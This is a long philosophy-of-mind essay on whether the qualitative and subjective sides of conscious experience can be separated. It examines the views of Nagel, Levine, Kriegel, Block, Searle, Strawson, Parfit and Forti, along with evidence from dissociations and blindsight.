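# Can the Qualitative and Subjective Sides of Conscious Experience Be Separated?

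## The two sides of experience and what separating them would mean

When someone bites into a slice of lemon, the experience has a felt quality, sharp and sour. The sourness is also there for the person biting and for nobody else at the table. Philosophers of mind call the felt quality the *qualitative character* of the experience, and its being there for a subject the *subjective character*. Some hold that neither makes sense without the other, so the division exists only in our concepts. Others think the two are distinct features that can occur separately. In that case, a sour quality might occur in a mind without being like anything for anyone, or a subject might be conscious with no particular quality present. The dispute also matters in psychology and neuroscience, where researchers test theories of consciousness by looking for cases in which a person loses one feature of experience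 but keeps another.

### Quality and subject

Much of the vocabulary for discussing experience goes back to a phrase in Nagel's (1974) *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, which proposed that a creature is conscious just when there is something it is like to be that creature, from its own point of view. As Nagel noted, the phrase can mislead. It refers to how things are for the one having the experience, not to what the experience resembles. Bats find their way by sonar, and people can learn a great deal about how the sonar works without being able to conceive what perceiving that way is like. Nagel still assumed that it is like something for the bat. A state is phenomenally conscious when there is something it is like to be in it, and *phenomenal consciousness* is experience itself.

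Nagel used "the subjective character of experience" for everything that using sonar is like for the bat, including its particular feel. Later authors call that whole *phenomenal character* and divide it into a qualitative and a subjective side, so readers who compare them with Nagel can easily misread his phrase.

The distinction between the qualitative and subjective sides of experience comes from Joseph Levine and Uriah Kriegel. Guillot (2016), in *I Me Mine*, quotes Levine's original example of seeing a red diskette case on his computer table. The subjective side is that there is something it is like for Levine to see the case, whereas the case's redness is not "for" the case in any way. The qualitative side is that seeing it is reddish for him, when it might have been greenish or painful. In a review of Kriegel's *Subjective Consciousness*, Levine later used a ripe tomato to distinguish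 the fact that seeing it is like anything at all for him from what exactly it is like. The phrase "what it is like for me" covers both sides, and a speaker can stress either the *what* or the *for me*.

Kriegel treats the difference between subjective and qualitative character as one of generality. Tasting a lemon feels nothing like hearing a trumpet, yet each is like something for its subject. Subjective character is what stays constant from one experience to the next, and qualitative character is what varies. In the *Précis of Subjective consciousness*, Kriegel speaks of a "bluish way it is like for me" to look at the sky. Hearing a trumpet would be like something for me in a different way, and these ways are all specific forms of one general feature. Philosophers call the general feature a *determinable* and its specific forms *determinates*. Being red, for example, is a determinate of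 being coloured. If the comparison holds, an experience has subjective character by having some qualitative character or other, much as a ball is coloured by being red.

McClelland (2015), in *Can self-representationalism explain away the apparent irreducibility of consciousness?*, calls the view modelled on colour *inseparatism* and contrasts it with *separatism*, on which the two sides are discrete properties and an ordinary experience happens to have both. He stresses that the distinction between the sides is neutral between these views. He also matches each side with a thought experiment. A philosophical *zombie* is a physical duplicate of a person, but there is nothing it is like to be that duplicate, so the two differ in subjective character. In the *inverted qualia* case, the duplicate is conscious but its experiences have different colour qualities, so the two differ in qualitative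 character. Philosophers use both cases to ask whether the physical facts fix the facts about experience, but neither case separates the two sides. The zombie, as people usually describe it, lacks felt qualities as well as subjective character, and the inverted twin still has both.

"Subjective character" needs some care of its own. Guillot's main complaint is that the term and its many stand-ins ("me-ishness", "first-personal givenness", "sense of ownership") run three notions together:

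- *For-me-ness* is the taster's awareness of the lemon experience itself, a special awareness that she has merely by having the experience and that nobody else can have of it.
- *Me-ness* is her awareness of herself in having it.
- *Mineness* is her awareness of the experience as her own.

Guillot writes for-me-ness, me-ness and mineness as relations, with *s* for the subject and *x* for the experience. For-me-ness, R₁(*s*, *x*), links a subject to an experience. Me-ness, R₂(*s*, *s*), links the subject to herself. Mineness, R₃(*s*, [R₁(*s*, *x*)]), links the subject to the fact that the experience is for her. For-me-ness does not by itself imply the other two, because R₁ requires only that something appear to the subject, not that she also appear to herself. The implication needs a further premise, for example that the self is the stream of experience. So if a patient says that a thought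 does not seem to be hers, her report concerns mineness, and showing that the thought was not *for* her takes further argument. Levine and Kriegel contrast for-me-ness with qualitative character, and "subjective character" without further qualification means for-me-ness.

### Experience and access

Ned Block's distinction is easily confused with Levine's and Kriegel's, but it is different. In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, Block (1995) distinguished phenomenal consciousness from *access consciousness*. He admitted that he could not define phenomenal consciousness without circularity, so he gave examples, such as seeing, hearing, tasting and being in pain. He defined a state as access-conscious if, because a person is in it, its content is ready for use as a premise in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. Block did not insist on speech, since he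 wanted to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states, but he thought that being able to report a content is often the best practical guide to access consciousness.

In Block's best-known example, someone deep in conversation realises at noon that a noisy pneumatic drill has been digging up the street outside for some time. Block says she was phenomenally conscious of the noise all along but became access-conscious of it only at noon.

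If that description is right, the noise was already loud and rattling in the minutes before noon, which is its qualitative character, and it was already that way for her, which is its subjective character. But it played no part in her reasoning, her talk or her decisions about whether to shut the window. Both sides of Levine's and Kriegel's distinction therefore fall within phenomenal consciousness. Block's remarks fit this. He says that experiences often have a "me-ishness" about them, and that seeing red and seeing green are alike in this respect but differ in how they feel. He draws this contrast within experience, without mentioning what the subject can do with the experience.

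The drill example is contestable. Block's definition of access requires only that a content be ready for use, and the noise arguably was, since the speaker could have noticed it at any moment. This objection challenges the claim that the case separates experience from access, but it gives no reason to think that access and subjective character are the same thing.

Some authors do hold that an experience is for someone when it is accessible in the right way. Levine notes that certain representationalists, who explain the felt quality of an experience by what it represents, explain its subjective character as a disposition to be available for things like report and the planning of action. This may be true, but it is a theory and doesn't follow from the meaning of the words. Accepting it changes how one reads experiments. Those who accept it take evidence that a person lacks access to a content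 as evidence that the content is not for her, while others treat these as separate findings.

### What "inseparable" can mean

Two different concepts can refer to the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness* (2004) says that the many concepts of consciousness may capture aspects of a single phenomenon. Polák's *Conscious and Unconscious Qualities* (2024) classifies the possible ways two of these concepts, felt quality and consciousness, could be related.

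The qualitative and subjective sides of experience may be inseparable both in concept and in fact. "Phenomenal" then means "conscious", the two sides are identical, and there is no need to explain why they always occur together. Polák takes this to be the orthodox position. Second, they may be separable in concept only. His example is Jesse Prinz's theory, on which a pattern of neural activity determines which quality is involved, while attention and synchronised firing make it conscious. These processes are distinct, but a phenomenal experience occurs only when both take place. Third, the two sides may be separable in both concept and fact, so that a quality can occur without anyone being conscious of it. Polák defends this third view, which he calls the *dual view*.

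The scheme also applies to quality and subjective character, once we adjust for a difference in terminology. Polák uses "subjective character" to mean a vividness that he thinks all conscious experience shares, whereas Kriegel uses it to mean for-me-ness. As Guillot presents it, the distinction Levine and Kriegel draw is of the "concept only" kind, meaning that it is a way of attending to two interdependent facets of one experience.

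The qualitative and subjective sides of experience might always occur together because of how brains happen to be built or, more strongly, because nothing could have one without the other. A single genuine case of one without the other would refute both claims, but repeated failure to find such a case is compatible with either.

One side of experience could depend on the other without the reverse being true. Polák holds that a state must have some qualitative character to have subjective character, that is, for there to be something it is like to be in it, but that qualitative character is not sufficient. On this view, an unconscious sourness is possible, but an experience with no quality at all is not. Someone who held only the reverse, that qualitative character requires subjective character, would rule out unconscious sourness but allow a bare awareness without any quality. To call the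 two inseparable without qualification is to claim that each requires the other.

Two things are *co-defined* when each can be specified only through its relation to the other, which is a stronger connection than always occurring together. In a stock philosophical example, every animal with a heart has kidneys and every animal with kidneys has a heart, yet a zoologist can say what a heart is without mentioning kidneys. Buyers and sellers are co-defined, because nobody can explain what either is without mentioning the other. Guillot makes a claim of this sort about subjects, experiences and subjective character. To be a subject is to have a point of view, a point of view consists of experiences, and experiences are states that are for a subject. These definitions don't mention qualitative character. A philosopher who thinks that one cannot say what sourness is without mentioning someone who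 tastes it needs a further argument.

### Dissociations and the evidence of reports

Psychologists test claims about dependence by looking for *dissociations*, findings in which one capacity or feature is present while another that normally accompanies it is absent or changed. Davies's *Double Dissociation* (2010) explains the method with two memory patients. In the dominant model of the 1960s, material reached long-term memory only through short-term memory, so intact long-term memory implied intact short-term memory. After surgery removed parts of both medial temporal lobes, the patient HM could no longer commit new events to long-term memory, although he could still repeat six digits forwards and five backwards. His case was consistent with the model, since long-term memory might need everything that short-term memory needs and something more. The patient KF, who had left parietal damage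 from a head injury, contradicted the model. Given two digits, he could recall only the first, yet he learned new paired associates, a standard test of long-term memory, at a normal level. Opinion then moved towards models with a second route into long-term memory.

The cases of HM and KF form a *double dissociation*, in which each of two features occurs without the other. Researchers value double dissociations because a one-way dissociation may show only that one task is harder than the other. Davies borrows an example from the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice, in which a patient can read common words but not rare ones. This gives no reason to think there is a separate system for rare words.

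Two patients can show opposite patterns of performance on two tasks even when a single system serves both. Suppose performance on task I withstands mild damage and then collapses, while performance on task II falls steadily as damage increases. A mildly damaged patient may then do better on task I than on task II, and a badly damaged patient may do better on task II than on task I. To rule this out, Shallice requires that patient A outperform patient B on task I and that B outperform A on task II. Meeting this requirement still does not prove that there are separate systems. Two people with blind patches in different parts of the visual field meet it, and nobody concludes that vision has a separate faculty for each part. Davies regards the step from a double dissociation to separate systems as an inference to the best explanation, which a better explanation can overturn.

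A double dissociation of quality and subjectivity would require one case of felt quality with no subject who feels it, and another of a conscious subject with no felt quality. To show only that one feature does not imply the other, a single genuine case of the first without the second is enough, as KF's was for memory. It is hard to show that a case is genuine. Memory researchers could test patients on digits and word pairs and score the answers, but nobody has a comparable test for whether sourness is present, or whether it is present for someone.

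Researchers rely on *reports*, meaning any response, spoken or manual, by which a subject indicates what she experiences. *The No-Report Paradigm* (2022), a review of methods, explains that an experience is directly available only to the person who has it, so it seems that researchers need her report before they can tie a brain signal to it. The review also notes that a person may have to direct attention to a stimulus in order to report it, and that reporting involves introspection and judgements about her own mind, so brain activity recorded during a report includes all of these processes. If Block is right that reportability is a guide to access consciousness, then a report is primarily evidence of access. Drawing conclusions about phenomenal consciousness requires an inference from that evidence, and drawing conclusions about one side of phenomenal character requires a further one.

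Kirkeby-Hinrup, Stephens and colleagues (2025) add in *Methodological issues in consciousness research* that the field has no agreed way of measuring consciousness. A button press is evidence about experience only once someone interprets it, and theorists who define "experience" differently will interpret the same press differently.

*When philosophical nuance matters* (2023) describes a case that needs no report, in which an awake person attends to a plain, clearly visible stimulus. An investigator can reasonably infer that she sees it, since he would see it in her place and their brains are much alike. That reasoning works because the situation is ordinary, and in ordinary situations the qualitative and subjective sides are both present. The proposed cases of separation come from unusual situations, where the investigator cannot put himself in the person's place so easily. Reports are also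 weakest as evidence in those situations. *Methodological foundations for locating the neural correlates of low-level visual experience* (2026) finds the worry that people experience more than they report well motivated for stimuli masked by a following image, for people whose attention is elsewhere, and for brain-damaged patients with neglect or blindsight, but much less pressing for everyday seeing.

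Anyone who claims that a case separates the two sides has to say which is present, which is absent, and how each was measured. People with blindsight, who have damage to the primary visual cortex, say that they see nothing in part of the visual field, yet some of them guess correctly whether a line there is vertical or horizontal. The guesses measure discrimination and the denial measures what the patient is prepared to report, but neither directly measures a felt quality or its being for someone. A theorist who says that the patient has one without the other has to explain how the guesses and the denial support that claim.

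## Searle's argument that a felt quality requires a subject

If the philosopher John Searle is right, no patient could have a felt quality that no subject feels. In *Consciousness*, a review article for neuroscientists, Searle (2000) identified three features that set conscious states apart from everything else in nature: a qualitative feel, subjectivity, and unity. He argued that each feature implies the next.

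1. A quality is a way that something feels. Tasting beer feels different from hearing Beethoven's Ninth Symphony, and neither quality exists unfelt.
2. A feeling needs a subject who feels it.
3. So wherever there is a quality, there is a subject.
4. Everything that one subject feels at a given moment belongs to a single conscious field.
5. So a state that has a quality and a subject is also unified.

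Searle concluded that quality, subjectivity and unity are aspects of one feature, which he took to be the essence of consciousness. He says in the review that he used to treat the three as distinct for research purposes, but changed his mind because they are logically connected. His older papers suggest that the larger change concerned unity. In *The Problem of Consciousness* he listed subjectivity and unity as separate things for a theory of the brain to explain, but he already treated "qualitative character" as another way of describing subjectivity. In *How to study consciousness scientifically* (1998) he objected to scientists who set felt qualities aside when studying consciousness, because he thought nothing would be left to study without them.

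Searle's claim that a quality must be felt comes from the way he uses the word. He uses "qualia", the usual philosophical term for felt qualities, as a plural name for conscious states. He even counts thoughts, since thinking that two plus two equals four feels different to him in English and in French, and he admits that this is trivial given his definition. Polák, who thinks that an unconscious sourness is possible, uses "quality" to mean roughly whatever makes a sour state differ from a sweet one. He could agree with Searle about every *feel* and still believe in unfelt qualities. Searle's argument therefore can't settle their dispute, because they disagree about its first premise.

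### Who or what is the subject?

The claim that a feeling needs a subject can be read weakly or strongly. On the weak reading, a subject is a bearer, the person or animal whose state it is. Parfit (1999), in *Experiences, Subjects, and Conceptual Schemes*, mentions the view that smiles depend in this way on mouths, and dents on the surfaces they are in. Hardly anyone would deny that experiences have bearers in this sense, but digestion has a bearer too, and that doesn't make it like anything for the animal. Only the strong reading yields subjective character, because it takes the subject to be a point of view present in the experience, so that the sourness is there *for* the taster.

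Searle's claim that a felt quality requires a subject can be read in two ways. On the weak reading, the quality needs a bearer, as his phrase "human or animal subject" suggests. On the strong reading, it exists only when some "I" experiences it. Searle suggests this when he says that conscious states such as pain have a "first-person ontology", a mode of existence that mountains and molecules lack. He must mean the strong reading if the contrast with mountains is to single out consciousness, because a smile also needs a living bearer, yet a photographer can see it as well as the person smiling.

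Searle also argues that two people at the same concert might have exactly similar experiences, but each particular experience exists only because its own listener has it. Taylor (2019) similarly argues that nobody else could have had the very experience you are having now, although no subject needs to have any particular experience at all times. These points are about who has which experience, and they don't show whether a point of view is part of what sourness is, since Taylor's claim would be just as true if the owner were a mere bearer of the experience.

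Galen Strawson defends the strong reading in *What is the relation between an experience, the subject of the experience*. He says that experience is necessarily experience *for* someone or something, and calls the denial crazy on its most natural reading. If an intense pain could occur with nobody in pain, he argues, there would be no point in stopping it, because no one would be suffering. A defender of subjectless pain could answer that the pain itself is bad, whether or not anyone has it. That answer sounds odd, but this may be because we usually describe pains as somebody's.

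Philosophers who accept experiences without a subject often blame this habit. Parfit held that a person's existence consists in the existence of a body and the occurrence of connected mental events. Sydney Shoemaker objected that this treats experiences as separate items, like bricks, and John McDowell doubted that we can conceive of thinking as happening without a thinker, like the weather. Parfit replied by imagining beings much like us who have the concept of a body, and of thoughts and experiences connected with one body, but no concept of a subject. They think of a pain as occurring, not as something somebody has. He was inclined to say that their way of thinking would be no worse than ours.

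He made this reply after giving up a bolder claim, that we could describe our own lives completely without mentioning people. Quassim Cassam had shown that this was false, because people have thoughts about themselves, and we can't fully describe the content of those thoughts without mentioning those people. The objection doesn't apply to the imagined beings, because they have no such thoughts.

They don't refute Searle, though. Creatures without the concept of a subject might still be subjects, and a pain that they describe as merely occurring might still hurt someone. Parfit is also mainly concerned with the person who owns many experiences over the years, whereas the strong reading requires only a point of view in each experience. Strawson insists on that point of view but doesn't think a lasting owner is necessary. He also argues that David Hume, whom many read as rejecting the idea of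 a self, never denied that there is a subject while there is experience.

A passing remark of Parfit's is more awkward for Searle. Nobody can be a parent without having had a child, but people who are parents would still have existed if they had never had children. Similarly, perhaps nothing without a thinker would count as a *thought*, but there could still be events that are like thoughts in every way that matters. Applied to Searle, this suggests that nothing untasted would count as a *felt* sourness, but something very like sourness might still occur. Anyone who accepts this has to explain what would make the event sour rather than sweet if it is neither for anyone.

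### Does a subject require a quality?

Searle argues that a felt quality requires a subject. If the two are co-defined, a subject must also require a felt quality, which his argument does not show. He does believe that every conscious state has some feel, but he presents this as an observation backed by examples and does not use it to argue from subject to quality. A graphical model that builds on his argument is meant to supply this missing step.

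Whether a subject also requires a felt quality depends on what one counts as a subject. Strawson distinguishes three uses of the term. A *thick* subject is the whole human being or animal, and a *traditional* subject is an inner self. Both can last through dreamless sleep, when there is no experience and no felt quality. A *thin* subject exists only while it is having an experience. Strawson bets that in humans no thin subject lasts longer than about three seconds.

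For thin subjects the converse follows at once, because he defines them as things that can't exist without experience and holds that every experience necessarily has content. He openly describes this definition as a way of talking about something whose existence nobody disputes. So anyone who adopts the thin use can accept mutual dependence. But someone who believes in a bare awareness without content would reject his claim that every experience has content, and his definition of "subject" gives her no reason to change her mind.

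Searle's step from subject to unity also depends on what a subject is. He asks the reader to imagine his conscious state broken into 17 parts, and says the reader will imagine 17 centres of consciousness, not one subject with 17 separate states. That is persuasive if a subject is a centre of consciousness, but then unity follows from the way he counts subjects. If a subject is a human being, unity can fail. Searle himself thinks that patients seem to have two conscious minds in one skull after surgeons cut the connection between the two halves of the brain, which would mean that one human being has two conscious fields.

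In *Conscious States and Conscious Creatures*, Bayne (2007) doubts that reading. In a typical experiment, the patient sees "key" on the left and "ring" on the right, says she saw only "ring", and picks out a picture of a key with her left hand. Bayne suspects she has a single field, which switches between the hemispheres as one or the other becomes more active. This would explain why such patients behave like anyone else outside the laboratory.

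### Building blocks or a single field

Searle used the unity of consciousness to criticize the *building-block* approach, which he thought most neuroscientists follow. They look for the brain activity that goes with one element of experience, such as seeing red, and hope to explain the whole by adding the elements together. Semir Zeki and Andreas Bartels went furthest, proposing that consciousness consists of many "micro-consciousnesses", which the brain then joins up. Searle asked who was supposed to experience them all.

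Searle prefers the *unified-field* approach, which treats consciousness as a single field rather than a collection of blocks. On this view, someone who wakes from a dreamless sleep in a completely dark room, feeling almost nothing except the weight of their body on the bed, is already conscious. Searle calls this state basal consciousness. Turning on the light changes the form of the existing field rather than adding a visual consciousness to it.

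The two approaches make different predictions about an unconscious patient whose brain is otherwise working normally. If the building-block theory is true, triggering whatever brain activity goes with seeing red should give the patient an experience of red and nothing else. Searle doubts this could happen, though he says that research might prove him wrong and that philosophical argument can't decide the matter.

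Searle therefore objected to the usual experiments. Some researchers hoped that comparing blindsight patients with sighted people would reveal what makes the brain conscious, but blindsight patients are fully conscious when they make their guesses. Viewers are also conscious throughout experiments on *binocular rivalry*, in which each eye receives a different picture and the viewer sees them alternately. Because the pictures stay the same while the experience changes, these experiments are good at finding activity that goes with seeing, say, a face. But Searle concluded that neither kind of study can identify what makes a brain conscious in the first place. He recommended comparing conscious brains with unconscious ones, looking for large-scale activity in the cortex and the thalamus (a relay deep in the brain), and then asking how the senses alter an existing conscious field.

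If he is right, these experiments can't separate quality from subjectivity either, because they change or remove a visual quality in someone who is having other experiences throughout.

Hohwy (2009), in *The neural correlates of consciousness*, supports the complaint about rivalry. Researchers can't learn what it is to have cancer by giving a carcinogen to mice that already have it. Hohwy says rivalry studies show how the brain selects a content for consciousness, much as a school's admission criteria show who gets in but not what it is like to be a student there.

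He also finds problems with Searle's alternative. One team used clicks and electrical pulses to the wrist to compare a patient in a vegetative state with the same patient after recovery and with healthy people. The conscious people showed a pattern of communication between cortex and thalamus that the vegetative patient lacked. But a conscious person also does more in response to a pulse, such as planning how to avoid the next one, and the pattern may partly reflect that. Matching the two groups more closely can remove the difference in consciousness that the comparison needs. When another team asked a vegetative patient to imagine playing tennis, they found brain activity much like that of healthy volunteers and concluded that the patient was conscious after all.

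Bayne also prefers the field model. People don't regain sight, hearing and emotion one after another when they wake. A building-block theorist can reply that a power failure turns off every appliance in a house without making them one appliance, but Bayne finds a single field the simpler explanation. Still, he calls Searle's dismissal of research on particular experiences "overly hasty". Some brain-damaged patients miss an object on one side when another appears on the opposite side, although their visual cortex responds to both. Comparing responses that reach consciousness with those that don't could show how a content enters the field.

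Bayne proposes that an experience depends on a loop between cortex and thalamus. Roughly, the cortical part makes it this experience and not another, and the thalamic part binds it to everything else in the subject's field of experience. He says neither part is enough alone, because there is nothing it is like to have a field with no content, and content outside the field is not conscious. Content and field therefore depend on each other, but this is a hypothesis about brains. If it is right, quality and subjectivity would have partly different mechanisms, which one could describe separately.

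### Starting from appearance instead

Searle and Strawson both think any account of quality must include a subject from the start. Bruno Forti, in *Qualities, subjectivity and spatial extension* (2026), divides an appearance into something that appears, the way it appears, and a subject to whom it appears. He instead takes the bare fact that something appears as basic and tries to derive the rest from it.

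Forti calls the basic property *thingness* and defines it as the materialisation of something that extends into space. "Materialisation" here means that something stands out in experience as an object, not that new matter comes into being. The simplest case is a shape on a plain sheet of paper, where the inner region looks like a thing and the outer region looks like the space it occupies. He thinks one can describe this relation without mentioning a viewer, just as Gestalt psychologists described how dots group together.

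The derivation starts with *spatial extension*. A thing with a definite enough outline has to extend in some particular way, and by seeing it we learn how, even if we have never seen the shape before. Forti takes this to be the main use of consciousness, and he had already argued in *What is consciousness and what it is for* (2025) that extension is more fundamental than quality.

*Quality* is the way something appears, which depends on how much it differs from other things that could appear. Red is closer to orange than to green, and its place among the colours helps make it the quality it is. A creature that could experience only one kind of flash would not see it as having any particular colour. Qualities also spread over objects, as red does over an apple, and so share their spatial extent.

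Subjectivity develops in two stages. Forti supposes that a conscious structure with only one sense would perceive itself as extending into space, much as we feel our own bodies, rather than perceive an outside object. When vision develops, its space overlaps with the space around the body, and objects appear within it. A world of objects thus forms inside a bodily, first-person world.

If the derivation works, quality and subjectivity occur together because they have a common source, and neither is part of the other's definition. This connection is weaker than co-definition, but it doesn't follow that the two can be separated. Forti himself says there can be no vision as we know it without subjectivity.

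Forti's argument is weakest where he says the structure "perceives itself". Being extended in space isn't enough for perception, since a puddle is extended and perceives nothing. To explain how an extended thing could perceive its own extension, Forti needs a perceiver, which is what he set out to derive. Searle could raise the same objection earlier in the argument by asking to whom the shape on the paper appears. Forti answers that appearing is different from appearing to a subject, but all his examples of appearing come from people looking at things.

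He also restricts the account to qualities such as colours and smells, leaving out emotions and the pleasantness or unpleasantness of sensations. By subjectivity he means knowledge of how one's own body extends in space, and he sets aside the subject who acts and wants things. He concedes that a scent or an abstract thought hardly seems extended, but replies that such experiences attach to objects or occur against a background awareness of the body. He suggests that in the brain, something like opposing forces between an inner and an outer region, perhaps in electromagnetic fields, might make an object stand out. He calls this a rough preliminary hypothesis and says it remains a hard problem why anything should materialise in experience at all.

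## Kriegel's analysis of experience as a quality given to someone

Searle argued that a felt quality needs a subject, but he had no argument that a subject needs a felt quality. Kriegel's analysis would establish both claims. In a passage of his 2009 book *Subjective Consciousness* that Guillot quotes, Kriegel treats bluish-for-me-ness, reddish-for-me-ness and the like as determinates (specific forms) of a single determinable, which he calls something-for-me-ness, or for-me-ness for short.

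### Scarlet and red

Scarlet and crimson are determinates of red. Anything scarlet must be red, and anything red must be scarlet, crimson or some other shade of red. Still, red and scarlet are different properties, since a crimson wall is red but not scarlet, and anyone can think of a wall as red while ignoring its exact shade.

If for-me-ness is like red in this respect, an experience that is bluish for me is thereby for me, and an experience can be for me only by being bluish, trumpetish or some other way for me. Neither the quality nor the for-me-ness would then occur without the other, although for-me-ness requires only some quality, not bluishness in particular. We can still distinguish them in thought by comparing experiences and noticing what varies and what stays the same.

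The determinates in this scheme are qualities *for me*, not bare qualities, and Polák could object at this point. Bluish-for-me-ness can't occur without for-me-ness, but he wants to know whether it contains a bluishness that can. Scarlet doesn't consist of redness plus a further ingredient that might turn up in something green. A square, however, is a rectangle with equal sides, and a rhombus that is not a rectangle also has equal sides. If bluish-for-me-ness is built like squareness, its bluish part might well occur in a state that is for nobody. The comparison with scarlet assumes that bluish-for-me-ness isn't built that way, so it states the inseparable view clearly without proving it.

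In *The Three Circles of Consciousness*, Kriegel also makes a stronger claim about for-me-ness than the comparison with red supports. Seeing blue and seeing red share a determinable, but he thinks they also share a specific element, strictly identical in both, which we can think about on its own even though it cannot occur on its own. He compares it to the keystone in an arch of thirteen stones. The keystone is just one of the stones, but if someone removes it, the arch collapses. The other twelve stones still exist, but they are no longer parts of an arch. Similarly, if a conscious representation of a red surface lost its for-me-ness, it might continue unconsciously, but it would no longer contribute to what anything is like.

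This moves Kriegel some way from the example of the scarlet wall. When an arch loses its keystone, the other twelve stones remain, whereas a wall that stops being red can't still be scarlet. Polák would call what remains of the experience an unconscious quality, and Kriegel calls it a mere representation. They disagree about whether a state that tracks red without there being anything it is like to be in it should be called a "quality", and the comparison with the arch can't settle that.

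Kriegel rejects the idea that for-me-ness is a detachable ingredient. On the "salad" model he rejects, which would be a version of separatism, remembering a brown dog combines a brown-dog feel, a feel of remembering and for-me-ness, each of which could recombine with other ingredients. The model includes a feel of remembering because he thinks experiences vary in more than their content. In his view, seeing rain differs from remembering exactly similar rain because we experience the rain as present when we see it and as past when we remember it, even though the rain we represent is the same. So the varying side of experience includes more than colours, sounds and tastes.

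### Two explanations for two sides

Kriegel explains for-me-ness as a kind of awareness. An experience is for me because I am aware of it, and he takes being aware of something to be a matter of representing it. McClelland sets out the resulting argument in three steps:

1. A conscious state is conscious because something represents it in a suitable way.
2. No separate state does the representing.
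3. So a conscious state represents itself.

Higher-order theorists such as David Rosenthal accept the first step but reject the second, because they think a separate thought represents the state. Kriegel replies that a separate thought could occur without the state it is about, leaving it unclear whether the person was conscious. It would also be unclear why a thought about a non-mental state, such as one in the liver, does not make that state conscious too. Neither problem arises if a state represents itself.

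In Kriegel's full formula, a state has subjective character if and only if it is "non-derivatively, specifically, and essentially self-representing". Levine explains that, first, the state must represent as minds do, and not as printed words do, which depend on readers. Second, it must pick out itself in particular, and not just fall under a description such as "all the mental states I'm now in". Third, it must pick itself out the way "I" picks out the speaker, so that its content is like "this very state".

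Kriegel explains qualitative character by what a state represents in the world. In the simplest version, seeing the sky is bluish because the experience represents the sky as blue. He complicates this because of evidence that women see surfaces as very slightly darker than men do. Suppose Norma and Norman look at the same sky and see slightly different blues. Neither is mistaken, but the sky can't be two shades all over. Kriegel concludes that they represent two dispositions that the sky can have at once, one to produce a certain neural response in perceivers like Norma and one to produce a different response in perceivers like Norman.

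Two explanations don't have to mean two separable things. A ball is coloured because pigment in its surface absorbs some of the light, and it is red, not green, because of which light the pigment absorbs. Nobody concludes from these two explanations that the ball could be coloured without being any particular colour. The explanation of its redness is a more detailed version of the explanation of its being coloured.

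Kriegel's two explanations don't fit together in this way as they stand. Representing the sky is not a more detailed way for a state to represent itself, and he accepts that brains represent things unconsciously. So a state could have what explains the bluishness without having what explains the for-me-ness, which would make the square a better comparison than the scarlet wall.

Kriegel has an amendment that repairs this. As Levine reports it, qualitative character depends on how a state represents *itself* as representing the world. If my visual state represents a tomato as red but represents itself as representing green, the experience will be greenish. Kriegel calls the state's actual content about the tomato its "schmalitative" character, and in ordinary cases the two agree. Any state that represents itself must represent itself as being some way, and "as representing blue" is one such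 way. Qualitative character is now a specific form of subjective character, as scarlet is of red. The drawback is that a felt quality no longer depends directly on what a state represents about the world. Anyone who believes in unconscious qualities can also reply that schmalitative character is what they meant by "qualities".

Levine doubts that Kriegel can explain how a conscious state represents itself. Kriegel wants to explain representation by causes, and a state can't cause itself, so he divides a conscious state into two parts. One represents the tomato, and the other represents the first part. The second part represents the whole state indirectly, much as a picture of the front of a house represents the house, and synchronised neural firing joins the parts. Levine compares this with how the brain combines "red" and "square" into a representation of a red square. Those two contents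 merge into one, but nobody has said what the merged content would be in Kriegel's case. If the contents do merge, there are no longer two parts, and if they don't, Levine sees no reason to call the parts one state.

Levine also asks what would happen if the higher-order part, which represents the experience, occurred without the part that represents the tomato. Kriegel can reply that there would then be no complete state to represent itself. But he has made felt quality depend on the higher-order part, so Levine sees no reason why the subject should feel any difference. If Levine is right, the qualitative and subjective sides stay together only because the higher-order part supplies both, and it's not clear that self-representation has anything left to explain.

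McClelland raises a different doubt, about Kriegel's attempt to explain why consciousness seems impossible to reduce to anything physical. Kriegel says we know most things through their effects on us but know for-me-ness simply by being in a conscious state, so it seems to be something over and above any causal role. McClelland finds this explanation credible for subjective character but thinks it fails for qualitative character, because Kriegel's account of the sky's dispositions, even if true, doesn't explain why the experience is bluish instead of yellowish.

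Kriegel answers that the mystery is about the world, since it is already puzzling how colourless molecules make up a red tomato. McClelland replies that philosophers still disagree about whether qualities belong to objects or to experiences. Even if they belong to objects, he argues, they are what distinguish one experience from another, so a theory of consciousness still has to account for them. He suggests combining self-representation with Russellian physicalism, the view that matter has an inner nature that physics doesn't describe. McClelland's objection doesn't refute the view that the qualitative and subjective sides are inseparable, because an account can explain why a thing has any colour at all without explaining why it has the colour it has.

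### Looking for for-me-ness

Many philosophers say that when they examine their experience they find tastes, colours and pains, but no "for me". Zahavi and Kriegel, in *For-Me-Ness*, reply that these philosophers are looking for the wrong sort of thing. In their view, for-me-ness concerns *how* a person experiences things, not *what* she experiences, so it is not a quality like the taste of lemon or the smell of crushed mint. There is lemon-taste-for-me-ness and mint-smell-for-me-ness, but no experience consists of for-me-ness alone. They compare it to the duration and temporal structure that every experience has, which are not further items beside the lemon and the mint.

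This is Zahavi and Kriegel's answer to both David Hume and Jesse Prinz. Hume wrote that he could never catch himself "without a perception", and they agree, since on their view nobody could. Prinz considers whether there is a special quality of "I", whether such a quality is made up of other qualities, or whether there is none, and chooses the last. Zahavi and Kriegel say he overlooks a fourth possibility, a feature of every experience that is not a separate quality.

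A related objection comes from the *transparency* of experience. If you try to attend to your experience of a lemon, you seem to find only the lemon, its yellowness and its shape. Zahavi and Kriegel accept this for perception, but they point out that someone's brain can register the same colour and shape unconsciously, as in blindsight, without the lemon being present *to* her. They say the difference is for-me-ness. Fred Dretske, a defender of transparency, accepted that on the stricter view of transparency, everything we are aware of would be the same if we were zombies, so we have no direct way of knowing that we aren't. Zahavi and Kriegel count this against him.

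The blindsight comparison shows that conscious seeing differs from unconscious registration, which almost everyone accepts, but it doesn't show that the difference lies in an awareness of the seeing.

Joseph Schear denies that we need any such awareness to explain how easily we report our experiences. If someone asks what you are doing, you can say at once that you are reading, but you can also say at once that the world is more than five minutes old, and you weren't conscious of that all along. He thinks a standing capacity for first-person thought is enough to explain such reports. Zahavi and Kriegel answer that you have had plenty of time to learn the age of the world, whereas you can report a new experience, such as hearing a knock at the door, as soon as it begins. They add that a capacity must have some basis, and that some creatures are conscious without being able to think about themselves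 in the first person. These points against Schear are reasonable, but the basis of the capacity might simply be the conscious experience of the knock, without any further awareness of that experience.

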